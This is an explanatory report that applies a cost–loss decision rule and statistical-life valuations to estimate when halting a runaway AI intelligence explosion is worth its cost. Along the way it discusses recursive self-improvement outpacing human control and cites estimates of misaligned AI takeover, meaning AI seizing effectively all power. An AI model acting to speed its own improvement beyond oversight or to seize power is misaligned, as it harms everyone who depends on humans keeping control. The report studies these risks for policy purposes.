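# How Large Is the Loss from Failing to Halt a Runaway Intelligence Explosion in Time?

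## The decision rule and the parts of the loss

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself and becomes far faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, in an essay about machines that could design better machines than people could. AI companies already use their own models to write code, run experiments and fix research infrastructure. *Technical primer*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this practice AI R&D automation. Better models can do more research, which can produce better models. If this loop ever runs without needing people to step in, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

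Such a loop could speed up AI progress, and AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. A government, or a group of companies acting together, might therefore want to halt an explosion early. But the early signs are ambiguous, so they could halt when nothing is running away, or let a real explosion run until a halt no longer helps. The second mistake could do far more harm than an unnecessary halt. Its expected harm is the missed-detection loss, L, and the size of L determines how sure anyone has to be before acting.

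The best public evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation nonprofit, spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's range for the true speed-up was wider, at 1.3 to 3, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported, but it judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most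 important stages of training on its own. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply, carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of the conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. OpenAI has said that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At the end of November, AISI wrote in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could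 outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to Inc. Russia, the letter also lists scarce computing power, a shortage of new training data, and models' trouble with ambiguous results as possible brakes.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is not yet an explosion, but it implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw no unredacted version.) Overall capability is the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements that get more out of each unit of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithmic part has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally,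 labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even holding the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that the uplift today is about tenfold.

Whether the loop takes off then depends on whether the extra labour from each better model outpaces the rising difficulty of new ideas. If acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Others expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz also grants that the publicly released models alone fit a pattern of one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes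 clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the chart.

Halting an explosion means stopping the training of more capable models, and their use in AI research, at every developer near the frontier. A halt comes "in time" if it takes hold while people can still enforce it and before existing systems can cause the catastrophe by themselves. Companies run their strongest models internally for months before release, so a ban on new releases would not stop them from using those models to build better ones. A pause at one company would not be enough either. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026 and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic finished training another unreleased model.

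### The cost–loss rule

The meteorologist J. C. Thompson set out the rule for this kind of choice in the 1950s, and Allan Murphy later built much of the theory of the value of forecasts on it. Suppose a fruit grower hears that frost is possible. Running heaters through the night costs $1,000, and frost without them would kill a crop worth $10,000. Not heating therefore loses, on average, $10,000 times the probability of frost, which equals the cost of heating when the probability is 10%. So the grower should heat whenever the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss, C / L, even though frost won't come on most such nights. A neighbour whose crop is worth $2,000 should wait for a probability of 50%. The same forecast can justify heating for one grower but not the other, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish probabilities instead of a plain yes or no.

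In this example, frost reliably kills the crop and heaters reliably save it. But an intelligence explosion may end well even if nobody halts it, and a halt may fail or only postpone the trouble. The loss therefore needs three parts.

- q is the chance that an unhalted explosion ends in catastrophe.
- D is the damage of that catastrophe. The missed-detection loss L is q × D.
- a is the avertable share, the fraction of the missed-detection loss that a timely halt would remove.

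Let p be the probability that an explosion is under way and C the cost of a halt, in the same units as D. Each cell of the table gives the expected cost of one choice in one state of the world.

| | Explosion under way (probability p) | No explosion (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | C + (1 − a) × q × D | C |
| No halt | q × D | 0 |

Weighting the cells by their probabilities, a halt costs C + p × (1 − a) × q × D on average, and carrying on costs p × q × D. Subtracting one from the other, the halt is cheaper when p × a × q × D is greater than C. Dividing through gives the action threshold, the probability above which halting is worth its cost:

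p* = C / (a × q × D)

With q and a both at 1, this is the fruit grower's rule again.

An explosion that would have ended well might bring enormous benefits, and the table leaves out the loss from delaying them with a halt. If that loss is B, the top left cell grows by (1 − q) × B, and halting is worthwhile only when p × (a × q × D − (1 − q) × B) exceeds C. For someone who values those benefits highly enough, the expression in parentheses is negative, so no probability of an explosion justifies a halt. The simple formula sets B to zero or treats it as already part of C, which is one of its more contestable assumptions.

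### A worked example

The reference cost of a halt, C, is 1% of one year's world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion. This figure is a placeholder, not based on any study of halts. A short halt that affected a handful of companies might cost much less, and one that lasted for years and gave up a lot of growth would cost much more. Because C is fixed, any change in the threshold comes from the loss alone.

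Suppose extinction is as bad as losing 120 years of output, a figure from a model by the economist Charles Jones. If every unhalted explosion ended in extinction and a timely halt always prevented it (q = a = 1), the threshold would be 0.01 / 120, or about 1 in 12,000. If instead an unhalted explosion ended in extinction one time in ten, and a halt removed half of that risk, the missed-detection loss would fall to 12 years of output. The halt would save 6 of those years, so the threshold would be 0.01 / 6, or about 1 in 600. Both thresholds are tiny partly because C is only 1% of a year's output. If C were 10% of a year's output, they would be 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 60, and if it were a full year's output, they would be 1 in 120 and 1 in 6.

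It can be more useful to rearrange the rule to give the highest cost worth accepting for a halt, which is p × a × q × D. Someone who thinks the evidence of late 2026 implies only a 5% chance that an explosion is under way should, with a = 0.5, q = 0.1 and D = 120 years of output, accept a cost of up to 0.3 years of output, thirty times the placeholder. Reasonable disputes are then much more about the values of D, q and a than about whether p is 5% or 10%.

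The rule also compares halting now with never halting, but a decision-maker could instead wait for better evidence. If another month would settle whether an explosion is under way, and a halt after that month would still come in time nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the avertable loss depends on acting today. The threshold for an immediate halt then rises about tenfold, from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 60. A fast loop removes most of this increase, because each month of waiting uses up more of the time in which a halt would still work. Gathering the evidence may also take longer than a month, since METR's study of a single company took eleven weeks.

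### Counting the risk once

It is easy to count the same risk twice, because p and q are both probabilities of bad news about AI. Evidence about the pace of research bears on p, the chance that an explosion is under way. Evidence about whether people can control and align much more capable systems bears on q, the chance that an unhalted explosion ends in catastrophe. The two can come apart. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. (Neither judgement is an estimate of p or q as such, since both concern particular models and a company's own threshold.)

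Published risk figures usually combine the chance that AI research runs away with the chance that this ends badly. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). A takeover means misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, whether or not people survive. Because this figure already includes both chances, entering the 10% as p and then multiplying by a q of 0.1 discounts for the same uncertainty twice and understates the case for a halt by a factor of ten.

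The fix is to drop q and compare the all-in figure with C / (a × D). If D is 120 years and a is one half, the threshold is about 1 in 6,000, and 10% is 600 times that. I wouldn't rely on the factor of 600, because a takeover that people survive may be less bad than extinction, and Christiano's number may include takeovers that need no intelligence explosion. His number may also allow for the chance that people halt in time, in which case multiplying by a counts the halt twice.

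### What moves the threshold

Since p* is a ratio, a tenfold change in any one term changes it tenfold, and the published valuations differ by much more than that. Part of the disagreement is over what is lost, with extinction as the extreme case. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster, however deadly, after which humanity survives, keeps control of its future and can rebuild. If one did a tenth of the damage of extinction, the threshold in the example would rise from 1 in 600 to 1 in 60. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of the future for good, is harder to value, because a count of deaths would leave out most of what is bad about it.

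The size of the loss also depends on which people are counted. The figure of 120 years of output is a present-generation valuation, which includes only people alive today. A longtermist valuation adds the people who would exist in the far future if humanity survives, and there could be so many of them that almost any probability of an explosion exceeds the threshold.

The remaining choice is a, the fraction of the loss that a halt averts. The example's value of one half is no better supported than the reference cost. A realistic value depends on which developers stop, for how long, and what safety work gets done in the meantime. If a halt only delayed the same explosion by a year, a would be close to zero, and even a very large D might not make the halt worth its cost.

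## Counting deaths at government prices: Shulman and Thornley

The simplest way to estimate D, the damage from a catastrophe, is to multiply the number of people it would kill by a price per death. Governments already use such a price to decide whether a guardrail or a limit on soot is worth the money, and it does not depend on any view about future generations.

### What the price measures

The value of a statistical life is the price governments put on small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group would then expect one fewer death and would together pay $10 million for it. The EPA stresses that this is not what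 anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death.

Economists infer the value of a statistical life mostly from the extra pay workers get for riskier jobs. They also look at what people pay for smoke alarms or bike helmets, or ask them directly in surveys. American agencies have arrived at similar numbers. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars.

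The underlying evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick 2024) points out that EPA's figure comes from wage and survey studies conducted between 1974 and 1991. The individual estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, and EPA calls them dated. But even if the official value were off by a factor of two, the error would be small next to the other disagreements about D.

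A government can also decline to use the price. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that its clean air rules avoid by cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). It then repealed its 2024 mercury standards with an analysis that quantified the cost savings but not the health benefits. The repeal faces two court challenges, according to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Mother Jones' opinion article *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026) objects that EPA still counts compliance costs in full, though they carry many of the same uncertainties.

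The chance of an AI catastrophe is far more uncertain than the number of deaths from soot. An agency that applied EPA's new standard to AI would set D to zero and keep C at its full value, so it would never support a halt, however strong the evidence of an explosion.

### The calculation

The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply the official price to disasters that could kill most people alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. (They cite Richard Posner, a US federal judge at the time, as a precedent for using cost–benefit analysis here, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*.)

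Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next 100 years, Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. He gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to such a catastrophe. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is 1.85% per decade. If such an event kills 5 billion people in a world of at most 9 billion, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

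The package of measures mostly targets pandemics. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs for the decade add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats, $10 billion for nuclear risk and $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. They round the total up to $400 billion.

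They then claim that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

- Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths averted.
- At $7 million per death, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
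- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit therefore exceeds the cost by about 60%. Dividing $400 billion by 181,500 gives a cost of $2.2 million per expected American death averted, or about $4.3 million after discounting the lives in the same way as the money. Both are well below the $7 million floor, and the current official value is twice that floor. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points. Using that cut, a price of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

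The case for the package is weaker if analysts price years of life instead of deaths. At $100,000 per healthy year of life, the package is worth $412 billion, which only just covers its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would be worth half as much, less than its cost, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still be worth what they cost.

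The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that match the present evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but they do not model how any single measure lowers the risk. On their conservative settings the package breaks even at a cut of 0.06 points, which is not far below the assumed 0.1. In the decision rule, 0.1 points out of 1.85 is an avertable share of only about 5%. If the true risk were a tenth of Ord's figure, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut.

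The $10 billion for AI would pass the cost-benefit test on its own with a much smaller cut in the risk of a global catastrophe, about 1 in 65,000. However, Ord's 10% for AI covers any catastrophe that destroys humanity's potential, including a takeover that most people survive, while the calculation counts only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. If half of that 10% consisted of takeovers with few deaths, the expected deaths from AI would be about half as large.

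### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley use "longtermism" to mean a particular concern with making humanity's long-term future go well. In one prominent longtermist argument, extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this argument, partly because many people reject its premise and partly because its implications go too far, which they call overshooting.

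Once D includes future people, the highest acceptable cost can exceed everything the present generation owns, even when the reduction in risk is minuscule. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government that accepted this might build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. It might also pay researchers large salaries to work on something other than risky technologies, even those that pose only very small risks. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government, so the policy could not last in a democracy. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, and so rarely requires them to pay much more than that.

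Posner made a similar point about extreme costs. Shulman and Thornley also warn against a hybrid of the two approaches, for which they cite Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). The hybrid counts future people when calculating the cost per life saved, then compares that cost with a threshold from ordinary policy, which reflects what societies spend on people alive now. Almost any measure against extinction would pass this test, and governments that funded them all would spend more than most citizens would accept.

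Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost–benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. They argue that the best measures against AI and pandemic risks already pass a cost–benefit test, and that each further measure reduces risk by less. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and a monitoring network halves the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

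This reasoning carries over less well to a halt. A halt is expensive and might remove a large share of the risk that safety research leaves behind, so the two policies could differ on it. Whether they do depends on the numbers. The overshoot argument is an objection to extreme sacrifice for tiny reductions in risk, and someone who puts the risk of takeover at several percent can support a costly halt without counting any future people.

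The objection is also strongest against a policy that gives the future unlimited weight. A government could give it some weight and limit the sacrifice, as governments do when they preserve wilderness. Shulman and Thornley propose something similar. They argue that cost–benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to honor a moral commitment, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. The Justice Department has already counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would contribute $5 a year each for the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which would save few people alive today but might let survivors rebuild.

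Longtermists can try to raise that $5 by persuasion, and Shulman and Thornley see some promise in a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. Only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when prompted to consider long-term consequences. Still, Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not push governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

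### Does the price carry over to everyone dying at once?

EPA describes its price as applying to small risks, up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Shulman and Thornley's package stays within that range, since it lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 per year, but a halt might not. If there is a 5% chance that an explosion is under way and a 10% chance that it ends in extinction, a halt that removes half the risk lowers each person's chance of death by 2.5 in 1,000. If the overall risk were 10% within a year, as in Paul Christiano's estimate of takeover, and takeover killed everyone, the same halt would lower it by 50 in 1,000.

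Multiplying a price from small risks by a change that large overstates what people would pay. The official $14.2 million is roughly 160 times American output per head, so a cut of 50 in 1,000 would be worth eight years of income, which many people could not raise. Nobody could pay 160 years of income to escape certain death. This hardly matters for a halt that costs 1% of one year's output, because nearly everyone would give up 1% of a year's income to remove a 5% risk of dying. It matters for a halt that costs several years of output, where the official price could approve a sacrifice that people would refuse. (If the question were instead how much money people would demand before accepting the risk, their income would set no ceiling, and the answer could be higher than the official price implies.)

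Other considerations suggest the price is too low. Workers who accept a dangerous job for higher pay expect their families and countries to outlive them, which would not happen in an extinction. EPA lists whether a risk is catastrophic and whether it is voluntary among the factors that can bias a value transferred from one setting to another, but it finds no consensus on the direction or size of the effect for the factors that researchers have studied. Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing a death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic should be valued more highly than preventing a death in traffic, by analogy with official recommendations to value cancer deaths more highly than accidental ones.

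Measured by deaths alone, extinction is also only 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, whether or not the survivors can rebuild.

### Whose deaths, and at which price

Shulman and Thornley count only American deaths, which makes their conclusion harder to reach but leaves out most of the harm. In one of their examples, a measure costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under their conservative assumptions, this is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Much the same is true of a halt at the reference cost of $1.2 trillion.

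Counting deaths worldwide requires a price for deaths in poorer countries, where people have less money to spend on safety. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate that the average value of a statistical life is $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. At those prices, one death in a high-income country counts as much as about 60 in a low-income one.

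These values depend heavily on the income elasticity, which is the percentage change in the value of a statistical life when income changes by 1%. American agencies typically use 0.4 to 0.6 for changes over time, but Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, find that such figures seem nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations. In a country with a hundredth of American income, or about $900 per head, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the value a tenth of the American one. This implies that people there would pay $142, or two months' income, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. With an elasticity of 1, they would pay about $14. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate an elasticity of about 1.0 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for richer ones. The direct evidence is thin. Robinson,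 Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies across 172 low- and middle-income countries, several with significant limitations.

With an elasticity of 1 everywhere, each country's population is worth about 160 years of that country's output, so the world's population is worth about 160 years of world output. Viscusi and Masterman's averages, with rounded populations for the four income groups, give about 115 years of today's output, partly because they reflect the lower incomes of a decade ago. The table compares this way of counting with others and gives the action threshold at the reference cost, with q at 0.1 and a at 0.5 as before.

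| Deaths and price | D | D in years of world output | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-ninths of Americans, at $7 million each | $1.3 quadrillion | 11 | 1 in 50 |
| All Americans, at $14.2 million each | $4.7 quadrillion | 39 | 1 in 200 |
| Everyone, at a price proportional to national income | $19 quadrillion | 160 | 1 in 800 |
| Everyone, at the American price | $116 quadrillion | 970 | 1 in 4,900 |

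D varies about 90-fold from top to bottom, although every row uses the same basic method. The last two rows differ because of an ethical disagreement over whether the price should reflect what people can afford or be the same for every death. The American rows also assume that the United States pays for the whole halt. If it paid only in proportion to its share of world output, about a quarter, its threshold for preventing the deaths of all Americans would return to roughly 1 in 800. An agreement to share the cost would therefore strengthen the national case as much as persuading US officials to count foreign deaths at income-adjusted prices.

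Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% would support the halt in every row. If the halt instead cost 10% of a year's output, they would still support it in the two global rows, but they would be almost exactly at the threshold when counting all Americans and would oppose it under Shulman and Thornley's conservative settings.

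## How much survival is worth to people alive now: Jones's model

Multiplying deaths by an official dollar value per life becomes unreliable once the sacrifice gets large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford starts from the same kind of value but also models the sacrifice. A person in his model gives up consumption now for a better chance of being alive later, and each further dollar given up hurts more than the last. The model gives no weight to people not yet born unless Jones adds them.

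### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones begins with the sacrifice Americans made during Covid-19. The disease killed 1.3 million people in the United States and had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

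Dividing 4% by 0.3% implies that losing everyone is about as bad as losing 13 years of output. That is a poor estimate of D, because 0.3% is the share of people who died rather than the share the response saved, and Jones sees little sign that 4% was the right amount to spend. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%, which implies about 64 years of output.

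Chevalier (2025) adds in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that governments could give their own citizens priority for the vaccines they paid for. But a country that lowers the risk of extinction protects every other country too, so each has a reason to let others pay.

Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel, and governments have spent far less on it. She puts the chance of a collision that destroys the United States, or a large part of it, at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it for at most $3 billion. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

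People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may misjudge very small probabilities. The second explanation fits better with a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do asteroid defence at all. The $0.75 million is also a lower bound on what the government would pay, unless NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to.

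### The choice between consuming and surviving

The person in Jones's model has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c. Extinction happens once or not at all, at the end of a period of T years, with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety costs exactly as much as it gains:

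u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what that dollar would have been worth as consumption. The right side is how far it lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c) × c)

The term η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the last factor is remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones uses 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 years for remaining life, and gets 1.8%. He regards these values as low.

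For a fuller answer he needs a curve for how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αNx)

With no spending the risk is δ0, and spending can never reduce it below (1 − φ) × δ0, so φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α governs how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ of the removable risk, with a baseline of ξ = 0.5. He also sets δ0 at 1% and φ at 0.5, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These are round numbers that seemed reasonable to him, and he varies them widely.

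### Why a remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, or 120

Jones uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million. American consumption per head was about $56,000 in 2023, so that value equals about 180 years of consumption.

The $10 million figure is for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live. If extinction threatens only after ten years, that person will have 30 years left, worth $7.5 million, or about 134 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year for those ten years reduces this by about a tenth, to about 120. But an intelligence explosion could be much faster. If the catastrophe came within a year, ageing and discounting would hardly matter, and remaining life would be worth about 174 years of consumption.

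Jones's model has no investment or government, so consumption equals output. In the United States, GDP per head is about $85,000, which is more than consumption per head, so the 120 years of consumption equal about 80 years of GDP. The worked example near the start of the report treated the 120 as years of output, which makes D about 50% too large if the cost of a halt is measured as a share of GDP.

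### What Jones finds

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
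| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Extinction threatens after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Extinction threatens after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

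When the money is more effective, the best share to spend falls slightly, because less money is needed to get the same result. The last row adds a future population the same size as today's. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because they are counted from birth, so the total value at stake triples.

He also ran 10 million simulations with the main inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk go as high as 10% raised it to 20.7%.

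Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. In Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × WTP is less than 1, where ξ is the effectiveness of spending and WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. It falls below 1 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is five times lower.

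### A problem with the optimal shares

These shares look too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At 120 years per life, that reduction is worth 0.4 years of GDP, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The spending is a share of income in each of the ten years, but the formula expresses remaining life as a multiple of a single year's consumption. Removing the extra factor of T turns the 3 in the test above into 0.3 and makes spending nothing the best choice in the baseline. This can be checked against the slides Jones presented in August 2025, in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth 0.25% of 120 years of GDP, or 0.3 years. The first dollars reduce the risk more than the average dollar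 does, but each still returns only about 42 cents.

The correction shifts Jones's conclusion to higher risks. With a ten-year period, each spending share he calculates is right for a risk ten times as large as he assumed. His 8.3% for a risk of 0.5% is therefore right for a risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians. But on his baseline curve, no spending is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2.4%, and the best level of spending would be zero in many more of his simulated runs.

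The slides also claim that spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. That could still be true if the first $100 billion reduces risk more than the baseline curve implies. A year of this spending would be worth its cost if it cut the risk by only about 0.003 percentage points, and a few neglected safety measures might plausibly do that.

### The threshold for a halt

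The value of remaining life does not depend on the mismatch, and neither does the threshold for a halt with a one-off cost. If a halt removes a fraction φ of an extinction risk δ, it saves φ × δ × 120 years of output. With φ at one half, a cost of 1% of one year's output is worth paying once

δ > 0.01 / (0.5 × 120) ≈ 0.017%

or about 1 in 6,000, the same as the earlier threshold for all-in risk figures. Here φ plays the part of a, and δ is p × q.

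The table shows how much the threshold changes with the value of survival. In every row, the halt costs 1% of one year's output and removes half of the risk.

| How survival is valued | D in years of output | Extinction risk at which a halt pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's asteroid spending | 12 | 0.17% |
| Covid-19 response | 13 | 0.15% |
| Jones, $5 million per life | 60 | 0.033% |
| Jones, measured against GDP instead of consumption | 80 | 0.025% |
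| Jones, baseline | 120 | 0.017% |
| Jones, catastrophe within a year | 174 | 0.011% |
| Jones, with one future generation | 360 | 0.006% |

The values span a factor of about 30, and even the top row is far below the 5% survey median. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, gives several reasons to distrust that median, including how the questions were framed and people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities. These concerns are fair, but the median would have to be about 300 times too high before the halt stopped being worthwhile in the baseline row.

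The share of the risk that can be averted matters more. On Jones's baseline curve, 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.35% of the risk, and the threshold is the 2.4% found above. A halt is cheap only if it removes a large share of the risk and research spending of the same size would not.

### What a halt gives up

Unlike spending on safety, a halt also postpones whatever AI would have done for growth and health. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the pace of AI development, so a society can't really choose the two separately.

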